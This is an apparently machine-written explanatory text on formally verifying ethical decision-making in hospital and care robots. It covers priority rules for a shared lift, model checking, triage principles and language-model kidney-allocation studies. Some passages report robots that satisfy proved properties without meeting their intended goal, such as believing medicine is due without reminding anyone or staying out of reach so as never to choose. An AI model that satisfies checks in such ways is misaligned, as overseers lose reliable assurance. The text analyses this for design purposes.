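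The researchers implemented only part of the reasoning and assumed that other software had already turned the sensor data into formulas. A later paper from the laboratory, *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, extends the approach to unreliable perception. Its premise is that deductive logic alone cannot resolve conflicts between arguments.

An adjudicator could help in a hospital if one robot reported that the lift was free and another reported that it was full. It would not resolve the lift case, where everyone agrees on the facts but one delivery still has to be late.

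### Three worries about the method

Bringsjord and colleagues raised three worries at the end of their 2006 paper. The first was Chisholm's paradox, which robots will face whenever people fail in their duties. They wrote that some logics could handle it and that they were working on software for those logics.

They also worried about speed, because a logic that can express more usually takes longer to reason with. The intensive care example needs only a simple logic, but even Asimov's first law needs a more expressive one, since it covers every robot, every human and every possible injury. They answered that the code and the relevant facts would probably come to no more than four million formulas, which the provers of the day could already handle quickly enough, and that provers were still improving.

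Lyon and van Berkel (2024) later helped with part of this in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, which gives a proof-search algorithm for a family of logics with several agents and obligations. The algorithm detects loops in its search, so it always stops with an answer. A hospital would also need to know that the answer will arrive within two minutes, the longest the blood can be delayed.

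Finally, the researchers conceded that the method does not work for every robot in every setting, because it needs an ethical code that people can write down. They recommended against using robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear language. By that standard, a hospital is not ready to send two delivery robots to the same lift until it can say which delivery should go first.

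### AI systems that write proofs

The worry about how much work proofs take looks very different in late 2026. Cook (2026) says in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing machine-checkable proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Cook wrote this in September, the day after OpenAI announced that it had settled a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the result with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step.

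A month earlier, OpenAI had announced new results on ten mathematical problems. It said that finding them cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model that found the results then wrote the Lean proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

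The seven-line proof about O* is trivial by comparison. A hospital could still use easy proofs to compare hundreds of codes or to repeat every check whenever someone changed a rule.

But Lean only checks that a proof establishes a given statement, so someone has to make sure that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false if a, b and c can be any natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

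Lean would accept this as a statement but reject any attempt to prove it, so the author would probably notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is harder to catch. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena looks at 290 theorems that came with code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

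Even an expert may struggle to check a long statement. An AI system from the company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions, although the proof's success is strong evidence that they are correct.

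A hospital could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose an engineer defines "delays the pain relief" as "delivers it after the deadline". Under that definition, a robot that never delivers the pain relief doesn't delay it, so R2 could obey O* by doing nothing. Lean would still accept the proof that O* leads to the best outcome, even though the patient would get no pain relief.

Mathematicians agree on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so they can compare the Lean version with the familiar one, but there may be no agreed version of an ethical code to compare with a formal one.

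AI can also help draft the code. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype in which an expert describes the robot's task and picks principles such as beneficence and privacy. A language model turns these into specific rules, but the user still reviews the rules and ranks them by priority before a planning program applies them.

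## Deciding which patient waits

To verify the arbiter at the lift, an engineer needs a rule that determines which robot goes first. Choosing that rule is a separate design step, and the specification must define the rule as precisely as the deadlines. Several rules that sound exact still leave some cases undecided.

### Seven rules for one lift

The table applies seven common rules to the lift case, where either pain relief arrives 2 minutes late or blood arrives 4 minutes late.

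| Rule | What it compares | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | The rank of each kind of delivery | Blood, if the hospital ranks it higher |
| Weighted harm | Minutes late, multiplied by the harm per minute | Blood, if a minute of late pain relief counts less than twice a minute of late blood |
| Fewest broken norms | The number of missed deadlines | A tie, with one each |
| Smallest worst delay | The lateness of the latest delivery | Blood (2 minutes against 4) |
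| First come, first served | The time of each request | A tie, if both robots ask at minute 0 |
| Lottery | Nothing | Either, at random |
| A person decides | Whatever that person knows | Depends on the person |

Strict priority is the easiest rule to specify and check, but it doesn't account for how late each delivery would be. It would delay pain relief by an hour to deliver blood a minute sooner, and a steady stream of blood deliveries could delay the pain relief indefinitely.

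Weighted harm takes into account how much harm each delay does. Suppose each minute the blood is late counts as 1 and each minute the pain relief is late counts as h. Sending the blood first then does 2h of harm and sending the pain relief first does 4, so the blood goes first if h is less than 2. Doctors and nurses only have to agree on whether h is above or below 2, which is much easier than agreeing on its exact value. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) uses weights of this kind in a new simulation, where a late minute counts four times as much for an urgent specimen as for anything else. However, the method assumes that every minute of a delay does the same harm, and a bleeding patient may be harmed far more by the fourth minute than by the first.

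Counting broken norms gives a tie, so a small detail can decide which delivery goes first. Suppose robot A is also carrying clean linen, due on the same ward by minute 10. Sending the blood first would then break two norms, while sending the pain relief first would break only one, so the arbiter would delay the blood because of the linen.

Minimising the worst delay puts the blood first only if "delay" means minutes past the deadline. If it means time since the request, the patient served second waits 12 minutes in either order, so the rule gives a tie. When only one delivery is late, minimising the total lateness leads to the same choice as this rule, but with a longer queue the two can lead to different choices. If one order makes a single delivery 5 minutes late and another makes three deliveries 2 minutes late each, the first has the lower total (5 minutes against 6), while the second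 has the lower worst delay (2 minutes against 5).

A queue and a lottery both treat the patients as equals. In a queue, robot A would get the lift by asking a second earlier, and the blood would be 4 minutes late because one corridor was shorter. A coin toss would make the blood late half the time. A coin toss is easier to defend when two patients have equally strong claims than when serving one patient first would clearly do less harm.

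*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) also describes general policies for resolving conflicts between norms, which can favour the newer norm, the one from the higher authority, or the more specific one. None of these policies helps if both deadlines come from the same page of a handbook. Even if one rule were newer, its age would be a poor reason to leave a patient in pain.

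### A patient or the charger

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. Driving drains its battery, and once it starts charging it doesn't stop until the battery is full. When a patient calls, the robot can answer or charge. It has only a probability for each possible request, from a glass of water to resuscitation. The design deliberately leaves urgency out of the call, because patients might otherwise mark every request as urgent. Wards competing for a lift would be similarly tempted to overstate urgency if the lift always served the highest-priority request first.

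The usual way to program such a robot is to give each outcome a number, called its utility, and choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average weighted by probability. Baum and colleagues argue that this method is not enough. Suppose a patient needs resuscitation now. The robot has enough charge to resuscitate them but not to reach the charger afterwards, and other patients will very probably need resuscitation later. If charging now would save 1.8 later patients on average, charging scores higher than saving the patient in the room. Raising the value of a life doesn't help, because it raises both scores by the same factor.

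Baum and colleagues write that at least some ethicists would say the robot should stay. Even those who disagree would probably not want anyone to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it drive to its charger would not trust it.

Their solution is to filter the options before maximising utility. Each principle has a condition and a set of options that it permits when the condition holds. The program finds the principles that apply, keeps those with the highest rank and removes every option that any of them forbids. It then takes the remaining option with the highest expected utility, choosing at random if there is a tie. For the care robot, the filter works like this:

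| Situation | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| The task is urgent | Answer |
| The task is not urgent, and the battery is too low to do it and then reach the charger | Charge |
| Anything else | Answer or charge |

The robot therefore stays with the patient who needs resuscitation, whatever the utilities are.

The definition has a drawback for a hospital with several layers of rules, because only the highest-ranked principles that apply have any effect. Suppose the top principle is "two robots never enter the lift together" and the next is "blood goes before pain relief". The first applies whenever both robots are at the door, so the program ignores the second and uses utility to choose which robot goes. An engineer could fix this by applying each rank in turn to the options that remain.

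### When the filter leaves nothing

Suppose the hospital gives "send the blood when it is due" and "send the pain relief when it is due" the same rank. If both are due at once, each principle forbids what the other requires, so the robot has no permitted option. Baum and colleagues call this a true moral dilemma and leave open what the robot should do. If it may take only permitted options, it stops, and both deliveries are late. The hospital could instead choose principles that always leave at least one permitted option, and a model checker could confirm that they do before the robot is used on a ward.

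Baum and colleagues also mention a more permissive filter, which keeps any option that at least one of the top-ranked principles permits. At the lift, this filter would keep both orders, and the arbiter would again have to weigh harms by comparing utilities. That is reasonable for two deliveries, but it would be dangerous if one of the principles were a safety rule, because a delivery rule of the same rank could then permit what the safety rule forbids.

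The strict filter also requires the robot to know whether a request is urgent, which it doesn't. A second version handles this uncertainty by weighing reasons, much as the weighted arguments about refused medication did. For each option, it multiplies each principle's importance by the probability that the principle applies, adds up the results, and adds the option's expected utility.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the task is urgent, and the principle for urgent tasks has an importance of 10. Answering then scores 1. If the battery is low and the principle for other tasks has an importance of 2, charging scores 1.8, so the robot leaves to charge unless the utilities change the result. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody could verify that this version always tries to save a life when there is any chance of doing so. For systems such as autonomous weapons, they would keep the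 strict filter, even though it can halt the system.

### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can answer that the robot that stays saves one patient but lets nearly two others die. Lost trust is also a result, so a designer can include it in the utilities. Baum and colleagues concede that this might work for a full moral agent that took such effects into account. But they argue that robots are not full moral agents, that consequentialism is not the common-sense view of morality, and that people want firm guarantees in advance.

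The argument about guarantees is stronger than the one about trust, because a loss of trust in robots is itself a consequence to be weighed. With the strict filter and full information, an engineer can prove that the robot never leaves a patient who needs resuscitation. With utility alone, whether the robot stays depends on every number in the program. But later patients may fare worse because of that guarantee, and a hospital should know this before it asks for one. The hospital could also add a rule that the robot keeps enough charge for one resuscitation and the trip back, so that the choice seldom arises.

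A robot that combines constraints with utility can still abandon a job it has accepted. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare five programs for a simulated rescue vehicle. In their main example, the user assigns the vehicle to John, a victim it must reach by a deadline, and on the way it comes near another victim, Sheila. A program that combines utility with a rule against dangerous ground takes a safe detour to Sheila and misses John's deadline. The "dutiful" program makes a detour only if it can still reach John in time. It collects John first and then has time for a third victim, Max.

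This is weaker evidence against utility than it appears, because the program's calculation covers only the time until Sheila is picked up, so it can leave out John's death if he dies later. The extra check is still useful for delivery robots. For example, it would let Robot B accept another job on its way to the lift only if the blood would still arrive by minute 8.

### Finding values that fit together

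*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) expresses each of the robot's values as a formula about the whole course of events, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". A moral conflict exists if no plan, however long, satisfies every value. The program then searches for a set of values that a single plan can satisfy, giving up as little as possible.

"As little as possible" has two definitions. Under the first, a set of values qualifies if adding back any missing value would recreate the conflict. Under the second, it qualifies only if no other achievable set contains more values. In the original lift case, both definitions allow "blood on time" alone or "pain relief on time" alone. With the linen on board, the first definition still allows either order, but the second allows only the set with the pain relief and the linen.

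Ranking the values can break such ties, because a lower-ranked value then matters only when the options are equal on all the higher-ranked ones. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers blood and finds people in its way. It can ask them to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot's highest-ranked value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone.

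A separate setting determines where the robot's own goals, such as arriving without delay, fall in this ranking. For a routine delivery they come last, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery they rank above the rule against annoying people, so the robot uses its horn unless it is near the operating theatre. Grandi and colleagues would not allow a setting that puts the goals first, because the robot would then sound its horn beside an operation.

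Comparing two given plans is quick, but finding out whether a conflict exists at all is much harder in general. Grandi and colleagues prove that detecting a conflict is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. The lift case is far too small for this to matter, but a planner for a whole hospital might have to accept a good plan instead of the best one.

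The logic also treats each value as either kept or broken, so a delivery that is two minutes late counts the same as one that is two hours late. An engineer could get round this by splitting each deadline into a series, such as "blood by minute 8", "blood by minute 9" and so on. Blood that arrived at minute 12 would then break four values, and pain relief that arrived then would break two, so the "fewest broken norms" rule would put the blood first. The tie would disappear although nothing about the patients had changed. Anyone who uses the rule is therefore also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how to divide up the norms.

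A program can instead show people what each criterion would lead to. *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (Chapman, Patil and colleagues, 2025) does this for military medical evacuation. Its logic program sets up several optimisation problems with different objectives or constraints, sends them to a solver and presents the results to a planner. One objective favours severe injuries and short trips, while another is based on how soon the injured can return to duty.

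A civilian hospital would presumably reject the second objective, and could do so easily because it is written openly in the program. Chapman and colleagues report an average of 35.75 per cent fewer casualties than with standard methods, though on data created for military exercises. A hospital could similarly test each of the seven rules on a month of past lift requests before choosing one.

### Sickest first or most lives saved

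Doctors have argued about efficiency and fairness in triage for much longer than engineers have. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) summarises four groups of principles from medical ethics: favouring the worst-off, treating people equally, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. Hospitals often put the sickest patients first in normal times, but in a crisis they give more weight to those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for example, made saving the most lives the main goal in a flu pandemic.

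Echenique and colleagues illustrate the difference with one ventilator and two patients. Suppose, for example, that the weaker patient has a 30 per cent chance of survival without the ventilator, the stronger one has a 60 per cent chance, and the ventilator multiplies either chance by 1.5.

| Who gets the ventilator | Weaker patient | Stronger patient | Average | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
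| Weaker patient | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 45% |
| Stronger patient | 30% | 90% | 60% | 30% |

The greatest total benefit comes from treating the stronger patient, and the best result for the worst-off comes from treating the weaker one.

A hospital might decide to maximise the average in a crisis and help the worst-off at other times. Suppose it defines a crisis as welfare below 50 per cent, measured by whichever rule it is using. The crisis rule produces an average of 60 per cent, so there is no crisis and the hospital should have used the normal rule. But the normal rule produces a lowest chance of 45 per cent, so there is a crisis and the hospital should have used the crisis rule.

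Echenique and colleagues avoid this by shifting gradually from one rule to the other. In their simplest version, the welfare u of an allocation satisfies

*u = (1 − u) × average + u × lowest chance*

which gives u = average ÷ (1 + average − lowest chance). The average counts for more when welfare is low, and the worst-off patient counts for more when it is high. Treating the weaker patient gives 0.525 ÷ 1.075, or about 0.49, and treating the stronger one gives 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.46. The weaker patient therefore gets the ventilator.

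An arbiter with a special mode for busy periods could have the same problem. Suppose it switches to the most efficient order when more than 5 per cent of deliveries are late, and back to "sickest first" when fewer are. If the efficient order brings lateness below 5 per cent and "sickest first" pushes it back up, the arbiter will keep switching, and two patients with the same needs will get different treatment a few minutes apart. One remedy is to set separate thresholds for entering and leaving the busy mode.

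These principles also need information that the lift case leaves out. The two deadlines don't show which patient is sicker or which would benefit more from prompt delivery.

### How language models allocate kidneys

A hospital could describe both patients to a language model and let it choose which one waits. Researchers have tested such choices mostly in kidney allocation, because there are good records of how people answer the same questions.

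In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Across 14 such pairs, people picked the less popular patient 17.31 per cent of the time, while eight models did so between 0.24 and 6.19 per cent of the time. When given the option of tossing a coin, people used it for most kinds of pair, but the models hardly ever did.

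Some models in effect followed strict priority. In a further test that included general health, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People also tended to prioritise age, but might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78 per cent, and an engineer can check every branch of it. The models also learned to toss coins, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses came in cases where the people had made a definite choice.

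A later study by three of the same researchers, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), tested 19 configurations of 12 models on cases where one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to the illness. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose at random. Yet models and people rated the first patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost the same, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. Longer reasoning, if anything, moved the models' choices further towards a lottery.

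The two studies tested different models and asked different questions, with the second asking about responsibility and fairness as well as the choice of patient. Either difference could explain why one set of models almost never left the choice to chance and the other usually did. Neither study shows that the models were wrong, since ethicists dispute whether a heavy drinker should lose priority and a survey majority can't resolve that dispute.

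Who is described as making the decision may matter too. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. All the models favoured justice over the other principles of medical ethics, and they usually took justice to mean equal shares rather than priority for those in greatest need. They favoured justice most when a committee was deciding, but shifted towards the patient's benefit when clinicians were deciding and towards autonomy when patients were. The committees may have faced different kinds of case, which would explain part of this difference.

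In the lift case neither patient is to blame and nobody is dividing a budget, so these results don't predict which robot a model would send. They suggest that its choice could change with the wording of the prompt or the next version of the model. A hospital could use a language model to collect the facts about both patients and a written rule to decide who goes first.

### Asking a nurse

Several designs in earlier sections refer hard cases to a person, but it isn't obvious who that should be at the lift. Each ward's nurse knows only one of the two patients, and a transporter knows neither. A senior nurse who oversees both wards would be a better judge but is probably busier.

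Asking the nurse also takes time, and every minute spent waiting for an answer delays whichever delivery goes second. The blood must enter the lift by minute 2. If the arbiter asks at minute 0, waits the full two minutes and then sends the blood, the blood arrives at minute 8, just in time. The pain relief arrives at minute 14, 4 minutes late instead of 2, so asking is justified only if the nurse's judgement matters more than two extra minutes of pain.

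The specification should therefore name the person to ask, set a time limit and state what happens if that person doesn't reply. It might read "ask the senior nurse at minute 0, and if there is no reply by minute 2, send the blood". A model checker can confirm that under this rule the blood is late only if the nurse chooses to send the pain relief first. The hospital could avoid the delay by asking earlier, for example when a ward orders the delivery.

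Siwek and Świetlicka's new simulation gives some idea of how fast staff respond to robots. It uses the same Freiburg requests as their earlier study, again with two robots. For each new request, the main dispatch rule forecasts the weighted lateness of the whole queue if a human transporter takes it and if each idle robot does, including the staff time a robot would need. It then picks the option with the lowest total.

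Under this rule, the robots made 2.6 trips a day and called staff 6.5 times. Staff took an average of 6.3 minutes to reach the robot after a call, about three times as long as the blood can wait. Part of that time was spent walking, so a nurse might be able to respond faster by phone.

Where transporters did at least some of the robot support, 46 per cent of robot trips began when no transporter was idle if the dispatcher used the forecast, compared with 18 per cent if it sent about the same number of robots at random. The forecast leads the dispatcher to send a robot mainly when the queue is long, and the people who must load the robot are also busy then.

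A forecast that left out staff time did worse, even when the researchers limited it to about the same number of robot trips. Where transporters did all the loading and receiving, 95 per cent of its robot trips carried urgent specimens and 96 per cent were late. Specimens had four times the weight of other items, so when every transporter was busy, the program calculated that giving specimens to a robot would bring the largest gain. The robot then had to wait for those same transporters. Because the forecast left out this wait, the extra weight made urgent items late.

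Siwek and Świetlicka then added a condition, which they call an availability gate, to the main rule. The dispatcher sends a robot only if there are idle workers to load it and receive the delivery.

| Measure | Main rule | With the gate | Human transport only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot trips per day | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Calls to staff per day | 6.5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Minutes per day that robots waited for staff | 36.1 | 15.5 | 0 |
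| Trips that began with no idle transporter | 46% | 21% | – |
| Weighted minutes late per request | 1.081 | 0.994 | 0.968 |
| Staff minutes saved per day | 11.9 | 6.5 | 0 |

The gate nearly halved the calls and reduced lateness, mostly because it sent fewer robots. Human transport alone was still the most punctual. Urgency and staffing are again assumed, and the model also assumes that every worker answers every call and that an interruption has no effect beyond the time it takes. On a real ward, a nurse may ignore the robot or lose track of another task because of the interruption.

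Questions about which patient should wait would add to these calls, probably at the same bad moments, since robots are most likely to compete for a lift when the hospital is busy. If nobody answers within two minutes, the default applies, so it may determine most of the choices even in a hospital that thinks it has left them to a nurse.

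## Checking every sequence of actions by interacting robots

A hospital can test a priority rule on last month's lift requests, but next month's will arrive in a different order. Model checking covers every order the model allows, so it can find a fault that appears only when a third delivery arrives at a particular moment.

### A model with 15 combinations

In a simple model of the lift case, each robot is idle, waiting, in the lift or done. It starts waiting when a nurse loads it, enters the lift when the arbiter allows it, and is done when the trip ends. Two robots with four states each give 16 combinations, or 15 excluding the one in which both are in the lift.

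An engineer should keep the sixteenth combination, in which both robots are in the lift, in the model. Deleting it by hand would make "two robots are never in the lift together" true automatically, even if the arbiter's program would send both in. If it stays, the model checker has to establish that the program never lets both robots in together.

In the lift case, both robots start by waiting. Without a priority rule, they can pass through eight of the combinations. If the arbiter sends the robot carrying blood first, they pass through only five, in a fixed order: both waiting, blood in the lift, blood done, pain relief in the lift, both done.

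Four states per robot are too few to reveal one common programming mistake. The arbiter detects that the lift is free and sends robot B, then checks again before B has entered and sends robot A as well. Catching this mistake requires a fifth state, "allowed to enter", which raises the number of combinations to 25.

### Three properties of the lift

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "always", ◇ means "now or at some later point" and U means "until". In the STIT formulas, ◇ instead meant "in at least one possible future". WaitA means that robot A, with the pain relief, is waiting, and LiftB means that robot B, with the blood, is in the lift.

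| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Two robots are never in the lift together | □¬(LiftA ∧ LiftB) |
| Every request is eventually served | □(WaitA → ◇LiftA) ∧ □(WaitB → ◇LiftB) |
| The urgent request goes first | □((WaitA ∧ WaitB) → (¬LiftA U LiftB)) |

The last formula means that whenever both robots are waiting, A stays out of the lift until B is in it.

The first property is a safety property, which is violated if something bad happens even once. The second is a liveness property. No finite record can show that it has failed, because a robot that is still waiting might get the lift later. A counterexample must therefore be infinite, and the model checker prints it as a loop.

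All three properties hold if each robot makes one delivery, the blood goes first, and every trip ends. Engineers can add the last assumption as a fairness condition, which makes the model checker ignore any endless path on which something that should keep happening stops permanently.

### The pain relief that never arrives

Now suppose a new blood delivery reaches the lift every 6 minutes, each on a different robot, and let B stand for whichever robot is carrying the next one. The arbiter still gives blood strict priority.

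| Minute | Pain relief | Blood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waiting | The first delivery enters the lift |
| 6 | Waiting | The first arrives and the second enters |
| 12 | Waiting | The second arrives and the third enters |

The same thing happens every 6 minutes after that. The counterexample is a loop of two combinations, "both waiting" and "pain relief waiting, blood in the lift". All the blood arrives within its 8-minute limit, so a monthly report would show one unfinished delivery and no other problems.

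The hospital can fix this by limiting how many times the arbiter may pass over a request. A request that has reached the limit goes next, and if several have reached it, the oldest goes first. With a limit of one, the first blood delivery starts at minute 0. The pain relief delivery starts at minute 6 and arrives at minute 12, which is 2 minutes late, as in the original case.

The limit also allows a stronger guarantee than "eventually", which sets no deadline. If there is only one pain relief robot and the limit is k, the medicine arrives less than 6(k + 2) minutes after the request. The robot waits up to 6 minutes for the current trip to end and up to 6k minutes for the deliveries that go ahead of it, and its own trip takes 6 minutes.

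With this repair, every blood delivery after the pain relief is 4 minutes late for as long as blood keeps coming at this rate, because the lift has no spare time to catch up. Raising the limit to two would delay the pain relief until minute 18, and the blood after it would still be 4 minutes late. If the blood came every 7 minutes, the lift would catch up after three late deliveries.

The limit also breaks the third property, because robot A enters at minute 6 while blood is waiting. No arbiter could satisfy both properties here, because blood is waiting whenever the lift becomes free. If the urgent request always goes first, the pain relief never goes. The hospital has to weaken one of them, for example to "the urgent request goes first unless the other has reached its limit".

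### From 16 combinations to a million

Ten robots with four states each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations of states, or 255,879 if at most one robot can be in the lift at a time. A laptop can search all of them in either case. With four states each, the 30 vehicles at the hospital in St. Gallen would have more than a billion billion combinations.

Those figures don't include clocks, which deadlines require. One shared clock that counts the minutes of an hour multiplies the total by 61. Giving each of ten robots its own countdown from 10 minutes to 0 multiplies it by 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it is the main practical limit on model checking.

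One remedy is to count the robots in each state instead of tracking each one. If all ten are interchangeable, there are just 286 possibilities. With five blood robots and five pain relief robots, there are 3,136. Because counts don't distinguish individual robots, one waiting robot looks the same whether it arrived a minute ago or an hour ago. This method therefore suits the first property but can miss a robot that waits forever.

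### A home robot with 31 rules

Researchers have checked real care robots in this way for more than a decade, starting with single robots. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) studied Care-O-bot, a robot with one arm and a tray. It worked in a suburban house near Hatfield, England, that the University of Hertfordshire had fitted with more than 50 sensors. A set of 31 rules, such as "if the tray is raised and empty, lower it", controlled its actions.

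The researchers translated the rules, mostly one for one, into a modelling language called Brahms, and a program converted the result for the model checker SPIN. The model covers the hours from noon to 6 pm. The person can watch television, change rooms, send the robot somewhere or do nothing. They also have medicine to take at 5 pm.

SPIN confirmed four properties. If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there, and the same holds for the sofa. If someone is on the sofa and the television is on, the robot eventually comes over and asks whether they would like to watch together. Once it is 5 pm, the robot eventually believes the medicine is due.

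The last property is weaker than the original requirement that the robot should remind the person. A robot that knew the medicine was due but did not remind the person would still satisfy it. None of the four properties sets a time limit either.

*Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, a later paper by the same group (Webster, Dixon and colleagues), made the person in the model more realistic in three steps. The first replayed a log of real activities in a fixed order, the second let those activities happen unpredictably, and the third let them overlap. The researchers verified all four properties each time. This is better evidence about one robot and one person, but it doesn't cover a second robot. The original check used about 10 of the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a second robot might not have fitted.

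### Predicting who will fall into the hole

Care-O-bot's rules specify an action for each situation. A consequence engine instead predicts how each possible action would affect everyone nearby and keeps only the least harmful actions.

Alan Winfield and colleagues built one for a small wheeled robot that had to drive past a hole. One or two other robots played people heading for the hole, and the first robot could save them by driving close enough to make them swerve. It always succeeded when there was one person, but with two it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

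Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the scene on a five-by-five grid so that a model checker could cover every case. They proved that the robot always reaches its target, and that a person never falls into the hole if the robot believes both that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person.

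They had not expected this to hold for both people, because they thought the robot would have to abandon one of them whenever both moved at once. It held because the robot always drove to the far corner first. From there the hole blocked its path to the second person, so the robot never had to choose between them. The second person fell into the hole about 72 per cent of the time.

The proof is correct, but a robot can satisfy the property by putting itself out of reach. A similar property for the lift, "if the lift is free when the blood is ready, the blood arrives on time", would hold even if the arbiter kept the lift busy all day.

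Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any mix of four outcomes: a person or the robot falling into the hole, and a person or the robot colliding with something. That makes 65,536 combinations. The engine chose an action that put a person in the hole only if all four actions did.

The engine ranks people above robots, which doesn't help at the lift because both of those at risk are patients. It also looks only one action ahead and controls only one robot. Two robots with such engines would have to predict each other. Both would drive at the door if each predicted that the other would wait, and both would hold back if they predicted the opposite.

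### A third option

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a later version, the robot that ranked its tasks by Asimov's laws. Their results show that checking time can grow quickly even with one robot. The model checker needed less than a minute for each law when the robot had two tasks to choose from, but with three tasks the researchers gave up after a week.

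The model checker spent much of that week on impossible cases. It tried every combination of comparison results, including circular ones where task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1. The program chose nothing in these cases. After the researchers ruled out circular comparisons, each check of three tasks took about three days.

Assuming a consistent ranking was reasonable for their robot, because a ranking by distance to danger can't be circular. The assumption would be riskier for a hospital. If three departments each wrote one rule, the rules could put blood before pain relief, pain relief before specimens, and specimens before blood. An engineer who assumed the ranking was consistent would miss this, and an arbiter with a similar program would send no robot.

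### The most ethical plan available

The uncrewed aircraft that had to choose a landing site comes from *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). The aircraft compares plans by the number and seriousness of the ethical principles they would violate. The researchers proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

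An aircraft that wrongly believed a field was empty could land on people without contradicting the proof. Similarly, in a hospital, an arbiter that correctly gives blood priority would still delay it if someone had recorded the cabinet's contents as linen. The proof also covers only one aircraft, which doesn't negotiate with others over a landing site.

Five years later, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues studied rankings that depend on the situation. Their example is a version of the smart home that did not evacuate. People in the home benefit from being able to see in the evening but not while they sleep, so the program replaces some of its values when the context changes.

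The researchers tried two ethical theories. The utilitarian home adds up the value of each action's consequences, while the Kantian home rejects any action that uses someone purely as a means to an end. If noisy children are disturbing a parent, the utilitarian home switches on a video game for them. The Kantian home does so only if the parent is wrapping presents, because then the children also benefit from the goal.

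The model checker went through every sequence of contexts and confirmed for both homes that if there is a fire, the home eventually tries to evacuate. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so the result doesn't show that the home would try to evacuate soon enough.

The method requires that contexts which can apply together never give different values to the same thing, and it does not specify what to do if they conflict. A hospital could easily have such a conflict, for example between "visiting hours, so keep the lifts free for people" and "major emergency, so send all blood at once". The smart home is also a single program, and no other machine competes for what it controls.

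### Turning a ranking into something provable

All these checks search through states. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, prepare the problem for a theorem prover instead. A prover can establish that a rule always holds, but two conflicting rules can't both always hold. The researchers therefore combine the rules and their ranking into new statements that can:

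- Where the higher rule applies, the program obeys it.
- Where the higher rule doesn't apply, the program obeys the lower one.
- Where both apply and some action satisfies both, the program chooses such an action.

Their first example is a traffic light at a crossroads, which resembles the lift case because two roads need the same space. Prudence requires one road's light to be orange or red whenever the other road's light is green or orange. Urgency requires it to be always green, because it serves a priority road. Ranking prudence higher gives "orange or red if the other light is green or orange, and green otherwise". In the same way, "never enter an occupied lift" and "blood always goes" become "the blood waits if the lift is occupied, and goes otherwise".

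Another example, in which a program has to explain why it can't attend a meeting, shows what the third statement adds. The program ranks sparing people's feelings above honesty, so it must give a false excuse if the truth would hurt the organiser. Otherwise it must tell the truth, even though a harmless lie would also satisfy the higher-ranked rule.

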